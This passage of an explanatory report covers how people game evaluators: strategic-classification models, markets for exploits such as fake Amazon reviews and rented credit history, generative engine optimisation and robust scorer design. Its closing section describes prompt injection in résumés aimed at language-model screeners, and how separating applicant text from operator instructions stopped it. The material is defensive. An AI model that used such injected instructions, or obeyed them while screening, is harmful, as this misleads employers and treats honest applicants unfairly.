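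The gain can also fall while the mark stays fixed, if people who game the evaluator make gaming more expensive or risky for each other. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) returns to the parents who buy books to impress an admissions office. If every family does this, books will no longer be cheap. A university may not notice a few applicants who falsely claim to be top of their class, but it may start an audit if many do. If the expected loss from an audit rises in proportion to adoption and reaches B when everyone takes part, the net gain is again B(1 − p).

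Hossain and colleagues extend the standard payoff by also subtracting the harm that other people's changes cause. They prove that only one stable outcome exists if any two people affect each other equally and the harms and costs meet certain mathematical conditions. An operator who knew the costs and harms could then calculate this outcome and train the scorer for it, but few operators know them.

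### Why people keep paying

People may have good reason to keep using an exploit even when it no longer gives anyone an edge. Suppose again that an exploit always puts its users ahead of non-users among ten equally good applicants, but that every place in the ranking matters. One applicant is deciding whether to use it:

| Other applicants who use it | Average place without it | Average place with it |
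|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.5 |

In every row, using the exploit improves a person's rank by 4.5 places. If all ten use it, each person's average rank is 5.5, the same as if nobody did, but all ten bear its drawbacks. Anyone who then stops alone falls to last place. If gaining 4.5 places outweighs the drawbacks, adoption will rise until everyone uses the exploit.

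This doesn't contradict the fall that Baxi and colleagues measured. They compared each user's place with their place in a pool where nobody used the sentence, but an applicant has to compare using it with leaving it out while rivals keep using it. The experiment did not measure what happened to the résumés without the sentence.

Sourirajan and colleagues found that on gpt-oss-120b, the score of unaltered pages fell from 20.03 without rewritten rivals to an average of 17.99 across all levels of competition. Adding statistics to a page scored 3.05 points higher than leaving it alone when no rival had changed, and 3.66 points higher on average across all levels. For 12 of the 15 techniques, the advantage over an unaltered page was larger in the average that included rewritten rivals. On Llama-3.3-70B, the other model tested, most advantages shrank slightly. A site owner whose score fell could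 easily conclude that rewriting no longer worked, even though stopping would have lowered the score further.

*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) proves a more general version of this result. In its model, applicants differ in skill, the same effort is equally burdensome for everyone, and a school rewards applicants according to their rank. Once everyone has chosen their best level of effort, each applicant gets the reward they would have got if nobody had made any effort. The school in the model benefits from the effort because it values higher scores, whereas effort spent on an exploit produces nothing of value.

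The result depends on everyone needing the same effort to compete. Coaching reduces the effort needed for some people but not others, so it can change who wins as well as how much effort everyone makes. When Liu and colleagues give two groups unequal access to resources, competition makes the inequality worse unless the school designs its rewards to counter this. They also find that some randomness in admissions reduces the pressure to make an effort but lowers the average score of admitted applicants.

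Everyone would be better off if they all stopped, but each person does better by continuing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, mentions a model in which rivals face the same choice repeatedly and may learn to hold back. Holding back might work for a few large shops that watch each other's listings, but job applicants rarely compete with the same people twice and can't tell who broke an agreement.

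### When evaluators respond

When the mark is fixed, how long an exploit keeps working depends largely on how the operator responds. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models this with lenders and borrowers who keep adjusting to each other. Each lender sets either a moderate or a strict mark. Creditworthy borrowers, who will repay a loan, can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their application. Risky borrowers can pay a little to fake a good application or pay more to become creditworthy.

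Moderate lenders accept all these applications, including the fakes. Strict lenders accept only creditworthy borrowers who have strengthened their applications, because risky borrowers don't meet the strict standard even after real improvement.

In the main example, half the borrowers are creditworthy. A lender gains 10 from a loan that a borrower repays and loses 50 on one that a borrower doesn't. A loan is worth 50 to the borrower, faking costs 1, and improving or strengthening an application costs 5. If each choice starts out equally common within its group, the average payoffs are:

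| Group | Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Moderate mark | −5 |
| Lenders | Strict mark | 2.5 |
| Creditworthy borrowers | Apply as they are | 25 |
| Creditworthy borrowers | Strengthen the application | 45 |
| Risky borrowers | Fake | 24 |
| Risky borrowers | Improve | 20 |

Choices then spread according to replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary biology. A choice becomes more common when its payoff is above the average for its group, and the larger the difference, the faster it spreads. This is a simple model of people copying what works, even if they don't understand the scoring rule.

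In this example, strict lending, stronger applications and faking all spread. Eventually all lenders are strict, all creditworthy borrowers pay to strengthen their applications, and all risky borrowers fake and get rejected. Every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried led there. The lenders make no errors, but creditworthy people pay for this and risky borrowers have no reason to improve. (If risky borrowers could also do nothing, they would stop faking once every lender was strict.)

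Faking can continue to succeed if there are enough creditworthy borrowers. Suppose every risky borrower fakes and no creditworthy borrower does. A moderate lender still profits if more than five in six borrowers are creditworthy, because its gains from good loans exceed its losses from the fakers. A strict lender would avoid the fakers but also reject every creditworthy borrower, so no lender has a reason to become strict on its own.

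#### Faster retraining

Retraining an evaluator faster can make it more likely to end up accepting fakes. Couto and colleagues tested this with lenders and borrowers, setting 85% of borrowers as creditworthy and the gain from each good loan at 20. When lenders and borrowers adjusted at the same speed, 30% of starting points ended with moderate lenders who accepted fakes. When lenders adjusted five times faster, the share rose to 52%.

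The payoffs suggest why. Strict lenders lose good customers when many creditworthy borrowers haven't yet strengthened their applications, so lenders have a reason to become moderate. Once more than 90% of lenders are moderate, creditworthy borrowers have no reason to pay for a stronger application. Fast lenders may reach this point before many borrowers have adjusted, and then can't become strict again without losing good customers. They earn an average of 9.5 per applicant, but would earn 17 if all lenders were strict and creditworthy borrowers had adjusted. Slower lenders give those borrowers time to strengthen their applications, which makes it profitable to be strict.

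This result doesn't justify slow retraining in general. Couto and colleagues point out that Zrnic and others found in 2021 that faster updates by a single decision-maker benefited both sides. They suggest that their own result may differ because they model many lenders. Their model also has only two possible marks and no real borrowers, so its practical use is mainly as a warning that responding quickly to recent data can lock in a bad rule.

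#### Detection and advice

Perfect detection changes the outcome completely. When moderate lenders can recognise every fake, 96% of starting points lead to an outcome where lenders are moderate, creditworthy borrowers don't overpay and risky borrowers improve. A borrower who fakes always loses the 1 that faking costs, while improving and getting a loan from a moderate lender is worth 45. No real detector catches every fake, so this result shows the most that detection could achieve.

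Couto and colleagues also tried giving people advice on how to qualify. Strict lenders told rejected applicants what to change and accepted those who really improved, while moderate lenders still accepted applicants who faked improvement. When all choices started out equally common, every risky borrower eventually improved. But about 65% of lenders remained strict, so creditworthy borrowers still had to pay for stronger applications.

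When most lenders started out moderate and most risky borrowers started out improving, the system cycled. Once more than 92% of lenders were moderate, risky borrowers gained more by faking than by improving, and faking spread. When more than 20% of risky borrowers faked, strict lending became more profitable and spread. This made improving worthwhile again, so faking declined and lenders returned to a moderate standard. An operator who relaxes a rule because gaming has fallen may therefore cause it to rise again.

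### Whom people copy

Copying can make gaming less effective. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022), an earlier paper involving two of the same researchers, simulated 100 people and one lender with a fixed pass mark. People who were rejected could improve or fake improvement, and larger fakes were easier to detect. Some people chose their best response, while imitators mixed theirs with the average change made by others they observed. The number of people the lender wrongly accepted rose less when there were more imitators or when imitation was stronger.

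Copying can lead more people to fake while fewer of them succeed. Suppose, as an invented example, that one imitator needs eight more points to pass. The people they observe have added an average of two, because most are too far from the pass mark to try. If the imitator gives equal weight to their own calculation and that average, they add five points instead of eight and fail. Another imitator, 40 points below the mark, would have added nothing without copying, but now adds one point and also fails.

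People who want advice usually look for someone who passed, though, rather than an average applicant. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) study people who copy an accepted person similar to themselves. The evaluator in their study is meant to treat similar people alike, so anyone whose application looks enough like a successful one has a good chance of passing.

In simulations on German credit data, more rejected people got accepted through this kind of copying than by gaming the system alone. The difference grew when the evaluator treated a wider range of people as similar. Across seven datasets, classifiers designed for people who game independently typically lost 2 to 4% of their accuracy when people copied successful peers. A classifier that Lv and colleagues trained on simulated copying did better, but they tested it on simulated behaviour too.

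The two results differ because people copy different things. Following the average change weakens a good strategy, while matching an accepted application reuses something that has already passed. Sharing a template or a successful résumé among friends is closer to matching an accepted application, and so is much paid coaching. Vague advice to "add more keywords" is closer to following the average change, since people may follow it without adding enough to pass. An operator who hears about an exploit should therefore check whether people are sharing complete examples or only a general tip.

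### Estimating the spread on a particular evaluator

When the pass mark is fixed, an exploit can look rare for months and then seem to take over suddenly. Under replicator dynamics, if an exploit's advantage stays constant, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor in each period. Suppose 1% of people use the exploit at first and this ratio doubles every month. About 7% use it after three months, 39% after six, and 91% after ten. The growth rate is therefore more informative than the current share. The growth rate may also change. Zhang and colleagues found that hidden text in résumés spiked in 2024 and became slightly less common in the most recent year.

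For a ranking, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* recommends testing several levels of use, for example 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and measuring the effects on both users and non-users. An operator can do this with a past batch of submissions in a test environment:

1. Add the exploit to a random 25% of submissions, then to 50 and 75%, and finally to all of them. Repeat each level with different random selections.
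2. At each level, compare users with non-users. At 100%, remove the exploit from one submission at a time to see what a person would lose by stopping.
3. Compare that difference with a rough estimate of what the exploit costs a person. Adoption is likely to keep rising while the difference is worth more than the cost.
4. Compare non-users with their own results at 0%. This shows how much the exploit harms people who don't use it.

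If the evaluator scores each submission separately and then sorts the scores, the operator only needs to score each submission with and without the exploit to calculate the rankings at every level. When a language model compares submissions side by side, as in the résumé experiment, the operator needs a new run at each level because one submission can affect how the model judges the others.

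## How exploits are sold

Many people buy an exploit instead of finding it themselves, so its price is one of the costs that limit its spread. The price depends on what buyers believe the exploit will do, which may be very different from what it does.

### What a buyer will pay

The most that a sensible buyer will pay is:

highest price = rise in the chance of success × value of success × chance that the exploit still works

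Suppose an applicant thinks an exploit would raise their chance of getting a job from 30% to 50%. The job is worth $5,000 more to them than their next best option, and there is a 50% chance that the employer has already fixed the weakness. They should pay up to 0.2 × $5,000 × 0.5 = $500 for the exploit.

Any risk to the buyer lowers the highest price they would pay. If they have a 5% chance of being caught by the employer and would lose $2,000 if caught, the exploit is worth $100 less to them. Free advice also lowers the price. If a free video would already raise their chance by 15 percentage points, the buyer would pay only for the remaining five, and the highest price falls to $125.

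An exploit is also worth less to someone who will be tested later. If the evaluator has a 10% chance of fixing the weakness in any given month, the exploit has a 53% chance of lasting six months, so someone whose test is in six months should pay about half as much as someone whose test is tomorrow.

An operator who sees people paying $500 for a tip can conclude that they expect a lot from it, but not that it works.

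### Why a secret is hard to sell

A buyer wants to know what an exploit is before paying for it, but once the seller has explained it, the buyer has no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for inventions in 1962, and it is now called Arrow's information paradox. Patents partly solve it for inventors by letting them show an invention to buyers without losing it, but someone selling a way to fool an essay scorer has no such protection.

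Each sale of an exploit can make later sales harder. Ten friends who would each have paid $500 can split the price of one copy and pay $50 each, and a rival can buy a copy and resell it for less. In a ranking, the exploit also loses value as more people use it. Wide use makes the evaluator more likely to notice the weakness and fix it, which ends the seller's business.

These problems are worst when the exploit is only information, like a sentence to add to a résumé. They are milder when each use requires something scarce. A merchant who knows how fake reviews work still needs a new reviewer for each review, and a borrower who wants to be listed on a stranger's old credit card account still has to find a stranger who will agree to it.

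### How sellers respond

A guarantee that refunds buyers who fail lets people buy a tip without inspecting it first, but sellers can still profit from useless tips. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $500 for a tip, and 30% of them would have passed without it. If the tip does nothing, the seller refunds 700 people and keeps $150,000. If it raises the pass rate to 50%, the seller keeps $250,000.

Sellers also display results, as the Telegram channels did by posting pictures of completed orders. Subscriptions help sellers deal with copying and patches, because a leaked copy soon goes out of date and subscribers are paying for the next version. Sellers can also bundle the exploit with real teaching, which a friend can't forward in a message and which stays useful after a patch.

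Software can apply a method without revealing it. Past the Bots, the company that sells résumé checks, offers a free audit without registration and has a separate pricing page. Its program compares a résumé with a job advertisement and lists the matching and missing keywords. The applicant sees the result for one job and has to come back for the next. The company tells applicants not to invent experience. Adding a missing keyword for a skill the applicant has gives the employer accurate information, but the same list would also help an applicant who lacks the skill.

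### Why useless advice can sell as well as good advice

A buyer usually sees one result and can't tell what would have happened without the advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 job seekers, about 390 got more interviews after following a tip that did nothing.

A rising trend can make an exploit look effective even more convincingly than luck can. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a website that altered some of its pages to attract visitors from AI search. Visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level, which a consultant could truthfully advertise. But visits to the unaltered pages also rose, to 3.5 times their earlier level, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this trend, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82, and a check against other periods suggested that even this increase could be due to chance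 (p = 0.16).

Sellers can also choose a flattering demonstration. The same survey reports a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to people looking for that kind of product. A client who watches the chatbot describe their company may think it will also recommend the company to customers. A seller can also repeat a question until the answer cites the client's page, because the sources change from one run to the next. When researchers repeated a question within a day, only about 34 to 42% of the sources cited in either answer appeared in both.

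Useless advice has some commercial advantages. It takes no research to produce, and developers can't stop its sale by patching the evaluator, because it doesn't exploit a real flaw.

### Fake reviews on Amazon

The best evidence on a market for exploits comes from fake product reviews. The evaluator is Amazon's system of ratings and search rankings, the buyer is a merchant, and the seller is a shopper willing to write a five-star review. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where merchants and reviewers met. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose merchants were asking for fake reviews, which the researchers then tracked on Amazon.

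The groups were easy to find through Facebook's search. On an average day in 2020 the researchers counted about 23, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews, though many people belonged to several groups. The reviewer bought the product, posted the review and then received a full refund through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a cash payment, which averaged $6.24. Merchants protected themselves by paying only after the review appeared, but this meant the reviewer had to trust a stranger to send the refund.

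He and colleagues calculate how many additional ordinary sales a merchant needs to recover the cost of one review. If m is the share of the price left after production costs, and Amazon takes 8% of each sale, the answer is:

sales needed = (1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08)

The 1.175 is the refunded price plus sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's commission. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, one review costs the merchant about $19.40 and each ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40 and each sale earns only $3, so the merchant needs 8.1 sales to break even. At the same price, fake reviews are a better investment for the product that is cheaper to make, which may well be the worse one. The formula does not include the risk of punishment.

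Once merchants began recruiting reviewers, their products received about twice as many reviews a week. The average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20. The reviews may not have caused the increase in sales, because merchants also cut prices and advertised more at the same time. Sales had also been falling for several weeks before the recruiting began, so some of the lost sales might have returned anyway.

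Amazon accidentally provided a better test in March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. Merchants who had recruited reviewers just before or during the deletions got little or no benefit from them. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* compares these merchants with the others and estimates that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

When merchants started buying fake reviews, their products had a median rating of 4.5 stars, slightly above that of competing products, although earlier fake reviews may have raised it. After the merchants stopped buying, average weekly ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose. He et al. conclude that merchants mostly used fake reviews to sell low-quality products, not to help good new ones become known.

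Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, after an average of more than 100 days. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days. Merchants had usually made the extra sales by the time Amazon acted.

### Rented credit history

In the United States, a credit card holder can add an "authorised user", who may use the card but doesn't have to pay the bill. The account's history then appears on that person's credit record, including the years before they joined. A 1975 rule requires lenders to take account of a spouse's shared accounts when the information is available. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without saying which were spouses, so scoring companies couldn't distinguish spouses from other users.

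In 2007, companies began selling this status to strangers. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains that the buyer paid a fee, part of which went to the card holder, and received the account's history but not the card or its number. Explaining the method to customers did the companies little harm, because a customer without a suitable friend or relative still needed someone to supply an account.

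The researchers, economists at the Federal Reserve, used 232,467 real credit records to estimate how much such an account could help. They added a spotless 16-year-old account with a $15,000 limit to each record and recalculated the score with their own model. The model's scores are percentiles from 0 to 100, so its points are not comparable with commercial credit score points. The average gain was 6.9 points, but people whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4.

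What matters to a borrower is whether the gain moves them into a better category. Among "subprime" borrowers, whom lenders consider risky, the result depended on why their score was low:

| Subprime borrowers | Share who moved up at least one category |
|---|---|
| At most two accounts of their own | 50.4% |
| Two or more late payments in the past two years | 7.9% |

Suppose moving up saves a borrower $10,000 on loans. The rented account is then worth about $5,000 to the first group and $800 to the second. Both figures are on the high side, because Avery and colleagues deliberately chose an unusually good account. A seller who charges everyone the same price will overcharge many people with a record of missed payments, who may be the most desperate to buy.

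The US consumer regulator, the FTC, accused a company called BoostMyScore of charging between $325 and $4,000 and promising gains of 100 to 120 points on an ordinary credit score within six weeks. The company settled in 2020 with a $6.6 million judgment, but had to pay only $64,863 because it couldn't afford more. In another case, a seller had promised that rented accounts would lift scores into the 700s. A scientist from FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, helped the FTC argue that they did not always do so.

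FICO, then called Fair Isaac, had already tried to end the trade by changing its score. In 2007 it announced that the next version would ignore authorised-user accounts. It later decided to count them after all, with adjustments intended to make rented accounts less useful. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that some abuse remained possible because the company still could not distinguish relatives from strangers.

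Ignoring the accounts would have reduced overall accuracy only slightly. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them, a standard measure of how well it separated good borrowers from bad fell from 57.1 to 57.0. But authorised users with few accounts of their own lost an average of 5.2 points, although most had presumably joined a relative's account for ordinary reasons. Dropping a feature to stop gaming can therefore leave a scorer's overall accuracy almost unchanged while harming the people with the least other evidence in their favour.

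More than 15 years after the change, Colorado's attorney general settled with a company that was still selling places on other people's credit accounts. The company had to stop operating in the state and pay $20,000, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Colorado credit repair company shut down for deceptive 'piggybacking' scheme*.

### Coaching firms after a test changed

On 7 August 2025 Pearson changed its English test, partly to make memorised templates less useful. Coaching firms that taught templates then had to explain to clients why they should keep paying.

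Vision Language Experts' *PTE Templates* told readers that templates had become less reliable. It advised them to keep a general structure and adapt the content to each question instead of memorising whole passages. The post also advertised updated lessons, practice tests and an online portal that imitates the exam, and credited its author with a "100% success rate". E2Language's *PTE in 2026* offered "flexible frameworks, not rigid scripts", along with live classes and practice activities, and claimed that E2Language had helped more than 2.5 million students succeed.

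These advertisements show what the firms offer, not whether it works. A success rate means little unless we know who enrolled, what counted as success and how many students would have passed anyway. "Flexible framework" could mean learning to organise an answer, which is a real skill, or a template with more gaps to fill. An operator could find out which by giving coached students an unfamiliar task that requires the same command of English.

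Pearson's change may well have improved what both firms teach, but it also gave them something new to sell. A firm that sold only a list of templates would have lost its product immediately, but one that also sold classes and practice tests could keep most of its business and give former clients a reason to return.

### Better placement in AI answers

Businesses can now pay for help getting chatbots and AI search engines to recommend them, a service usually called generative engine optimisation. The best-known figure used to sell it, a gain of "up to 40%", comes from an early experiment. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes giving a language model five web pages and measuring how much of its answer drew on each, with more weight for earlier passages. Adding quotations to a page raised its share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. The model was given the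 page, so the experiment couldn't show whether an AI search engine would find it or whether anyone would visit it.

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic recent test. The researchers published pages for 80 fictional brands, each with six versions of the same product that had identical specifications and almost identical prices. One version kept the original text, and each of the other five was rewritten using a different published method. The researchers then gave the links to three AI search engines and asked them to rank the six versions. They also gave the text directly to several language models, including Claude.

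The most successful method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text according to how a language model ranks it. The table compares it with the original text, where 1 is the best place and 6 the worst:

| Evaluator | Original: average place | CORE: average place | CORE: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 1.74 | 76.3% |
| Grok | 5.84 | 2.21 | 67.5% |
| Gemini | 4.88 | 2.01 | 66.3% |
| Claude, text only | 1.85 | 5.56 | 2.6% |

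On all three search engines, the original text also did worse on average than each of the other four rewritten versions. This is good evidence that rewriting can affect the order once an engine is reading the pages. But Claude usually put the CORE version last or nearly last, so a business that pays to do well on one evaluator may do worse on another.

The results for CORE were also unstable. When all prices were equal and the links were in random order, Gemini ranked it first for 82.5% of brands. When Kong and colleagues used two fixed orders, the figures were 24% and 29%. CORE had an advantage over the other methods because the researchers let it revise its texts further using ChatGPT's rankings of these same products. All five methods rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest business can't do. One of them, which adds statistics, gave all 80 of its descriptions numbers that the specifications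 didn't support.

The engines didn't have to find the pages, and rewriting can make a page harder to find. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a test on 171,003 documents that included the search stage. Rewriting the main text made pages about 9% less likely to appear among the top 20 search results and about 6% less likely to be cited in the answer. None of the 45 studies in the survey shows a lasting effect, across several platforms, on whether AI search engines find a page or on what customers do next. Kong and colleagues tested published methods, not commercial services, some of which may do better. A business considering such a service should ask for results from a random selection of its own pages, compared with pages left unchanged over the same period.

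### Why people share exploits for free

People give away many exploits that they could try to sell. When the pass mark is fixed, sharing usually does them no harm, as when Dana Simmons posted her son's method. Someone who has already passed a test has no more use for its exploits, even if the test is competitive.

Selling is also a lot of trouble for most people. A pupil with one trick would have to find customers, persuade them to trust a secret they can't inspect, and collect payments that could identify the seller. The income may not be worth the effort if friends will soon pass the trick on anyway. Giving it away earns gratitude and perhaps a useful tip in return.

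Some exploits work only if other people take part. Members of Instagram's engagement pods, for example, contributed effort instead of money and had a reason to recruit others. Some people share a method to protest against an evaluator they consider unfair. Businesses also give advice away as advertising. E2Language offers a free practice test, and Past the Bots offers a free audit.

People have more reason to keep exploits to themselves when they compete directly for a few places. The operator of a ranking should therefore expect open forums to contain more advice that people no longer need or that never worked, while the best current exploits are shared only in small groups or sold.

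### What the evaluator can change

Each part of the price formula gives the evaluator something to work on. Starting from the $500 example, and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Success is worth $2,500 instead of $5,000 | $250 |
| The chance that the exploit still works falls from 50% to 12% | $120 |
| Buyers face a 10% chance of losing $3,000 | $200 |

An evaluator can lower the stakes of any one score by also considering other evidence or by allowing retakes, though retakes give people more chances to experiment. Lower stakes also make a pass worth less to honest applicants, but they lose little if they can reach the same result another way.

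When buyers benefit quickly from an exploit, the evaluator's speed matters more than its thoroughness. Amazon deleted many fake reviews, but mostly after the merchants had profited. An exception was the purge of March 2020, which deprived merchants of the benefit they had just paid for. In the formula, if the monthly chance of a fix rises from 10% to 30%, the chance that an exploit lasts six months falls from 53% to 12%. The evaluator should fix only the particular weakness, because frequent changes to a secret rule also mislead honest people.

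A penalty lowers the price of an exploit only if buyers believe it will apply to them. He and colleagues found that products kept most of their improved search position for two months after sellers stopped buying fake reviews, and suggest that Amazon could penalise sellers by lowering that position. Harsh penalties require reliable evidence, because an honest merchant or applicant may be flagged by mistake and some buyers will have paid for advice without realising it was an exploit.

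Closing a channel where exploits are sold may only move the trade. Facebook periodically deleted the review groups, and new ones soon replaced them. An open group can also help the evaluator. Research assistants identified 1,500 products by reading the groups' posts one after another. Later research described in Nautilus found that products with fake reviews could be spotted because their merchants all relied on a fairly small pool of reviewers. If an evaluator acts on the products and reviewers it finds this way, the group becomes less useful to its members, even if it survives.

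Competing with the sellers may work better than trying to catch them. Free practice tests and marked examples reduce what people will pay a coach for the same help. Buyers pay for a tip because they believe it works, so the evaluator can also publish evidence that a popular one doesn't. But if it denies every false rumour and stays silent about the true ones, people will learn that the tips it doesn't deny are the ones that work. It is safer to fix a real exploit first and then announce that neither it nor the false tips work.

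## How to design a scorer that coaching distorts less

An operator can reduce what people gain from coaching through five choices: which features to score, how to weight them, what the scorer can read, what tasks to set and when to retrain. Making them in that order helps, because later choices rarely fix problems caused by earlier ones. If an essay scorer counts keywords, setting new questions and retraining more often will mostly change which keywords people memorise.

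### Which features to score

A useful feature is related to what the scorer is meant to measure and is hard to fake. An operator can check the relationship in past data, but data from before anyone gamed the scorer can't show how easily people will fake a feature once it affects their scores.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Their app imitated "digital credit" lenders, which use people's phone habits to decide whether to give them loans. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time, and some borrowers had learned to game the lenders. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), repeats a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent months working out a lender's rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

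The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not what people said or wrote. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment and had no reason to change their habits. In others, the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, such as three shillings (about three US cents) for each text sent in the evening. Comparing people on different rates showed how hard each behaviour was to change. The estimated costs imply roughly these responses to a payment of one cent per unit:

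| Behaviour | Extra units per person per week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who send texts | 0.2 |

Counting correspondents is harder to game than counting texts, because one friend can send 27 texts in a few minutes, while each new correspondent has to be persuaded. For the same reason, a shop should probably count reviewers with a long purchase history instead of reviews.

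Few operators can run a field experiment that takes months. A cheaper method is to ask people how much they would change a behaviour for a given payment. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) compares such answers with how hard each behaviour was to change in a field experiment. Respondents thought that receiving more texts would be slightly harder than making more calls, but it was about 13 times easier. Even so, the paper's model predicted that using the survey answers would give a rule for guessing income about 80% of the possible benefit, though it would give a rule for guessing intelligence none.

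An operator that scores with a language model can choose what to ask the model for, even though it can't list the features. Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested this in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), an audit of résumé screening. They gave four open-weight models 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs, with particular qualifications removed or added. Removing three required qualifications lowered the score out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs on every model. When the models could only shortlist or reject, the same change lowered the shortlisting rate in two to 12 jobs, depending on the model.

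A scorer that barely lowers its scores for missing qualifications gives applicants little reason to acquire them. Asking about each qualification separately would make the decision easier to check, but the models detected missing evidence at rates ranging from 26% to 87%. When comparing two résumés side by side, all four models favoured the one they read second, and with two of the models the stronger résumé won less than half the time when it came first. An operator that needs comparisons should run each pair in both orders.

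### How much weight each feature gets

The usual way to set weights is to choose those that best predict the right score in past data. For a scorer with one feature, this means choosing a weight β and a constant α to minimise the average of:

(y − α − βx)²

Here x is the feature's value before anyone games it, and y is the score the person should get. Björkegren and colleagues also account for how people will respond. They assume that a higher score is always worth more, as when a lender offers bigger loans to people with better scores, and that each further change takes more effort than the last. If changing the feature by an amount a costs ca²/2, a person's best response is to raise it by β/c. The researchers therefore minimise the average of:

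(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

This formula predicts what people would submit under each possible weight and how wrong the resulting scores would be. The best weight for a feature that is easy to fake is usually lower than the ordinary weight.

Faking raises a person's score by β²/c, so halving the weight β cuts the gain to a quarter. If everyone finds faking equally easy, they all gain the same amount, and the evaluator can subtract it to keep the scores accurate, although people still waste effort on faking.

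Faking makes scores less accurate because people gain different amounts from it. Suppose the weight is 3, and c is 1 for half the applicants and 0.1 for the other half. The first half gain 9 points by faking and the second half gain 90. If the evaluator subtracts the average gain of 49.5, everyone's score is still wrong by 40.5 points. With a weight of 0.3, the gains are 0.09 and 0.9, and the remaining error is about 0.4 points. Reducing the weight to a tenth therefore reduces the error to a hundredth, but the score also uses less of the feature's real information.

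When a scorer uses several features, the method moves weight towards those that are harder to fake. LASSO, a standard technique for simplifying a scoring rule, also shrinks weights, but it doesn't account for how easily people can fake each feature. As a result, it may keep a strong feature that everybody will fake and drop a weaker one that nobody can fake.

The method occasionally gives more weight to an easily faked feature. This can happen when people who deserve high scores find the feature easier to change than others do, because a large change is then a sign that someone deserves a high score.

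#### Results in Nairobi

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whose phone use resembled that of a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an ordinary LASSO rule or a robust one. They told some participants only which trait the app rewarded, and gave others the full formula and a calculator.

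For income, the ordinary rule rewarded making calls and receiving texts and penalised sending texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the penalty for sending texts by almost three quarters, and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to fake.

The table shows the typical error across all traits, meaning how far a payment was from what the participant's true characteristics deserved:

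| What participants knew | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the trait | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The full formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

While the formula was secret, the ordinary and robust rules had errors too close to tell apart. Publishing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%, but switching from a secret ordinary rule to a published robust one raised error by only 9.3%. In the 2020 version, which combined fewer traits, the figures were 23% and 8%, so the main result held when Björkegren and colleagues extended the analysis.

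People needed the formula to game the app effectively. 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants saw the formula, whereas 61% went against it when they didn't, although many of the individual estimates were imprecise. Participants who saw the formula were much like applicants whose coach knows the exact weights.

This is unusually good evidence, because real people responded to real payments and the researchers assigned the rules at random. But phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so payments were often far off even when nobody was gaming. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was within the margin of error. Björkegren and colleagues also preferred traits for which the two rules differed noticeably. They acknowledge that such traits may be unusually sensitive to gaming, so the robust rule may help less on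 a typical trait.

The method also assumes that changing a feature never improves what the scorer is meant to measure. That is reasonable for texts and income, but not for an English test, where a larger vocabulary may come from study. An operator of such a test should measure how easily people can fake a feature, not how easily they can learn. Changing a feature can also become easier over time, as coaches find quicker methods.

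### What the scorer can read

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's document as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in either. In the ranking experiment by Baxi and colleagues, adding one sentence often moved a résumé up. The operator can reduce this risk by passing on only the text that a human reader would see, marking where the applicant's text begins and ends, and telling the model to treat everything between those marks as evidence.

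*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested these measures on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained an instruction to the screener. With no defence, all 72 instructions worked. Filters that removed hidden text and suspicious phrases still let 12 through. Separating the applicant's text from the operator's instructions stopped all 72, even without the filters.

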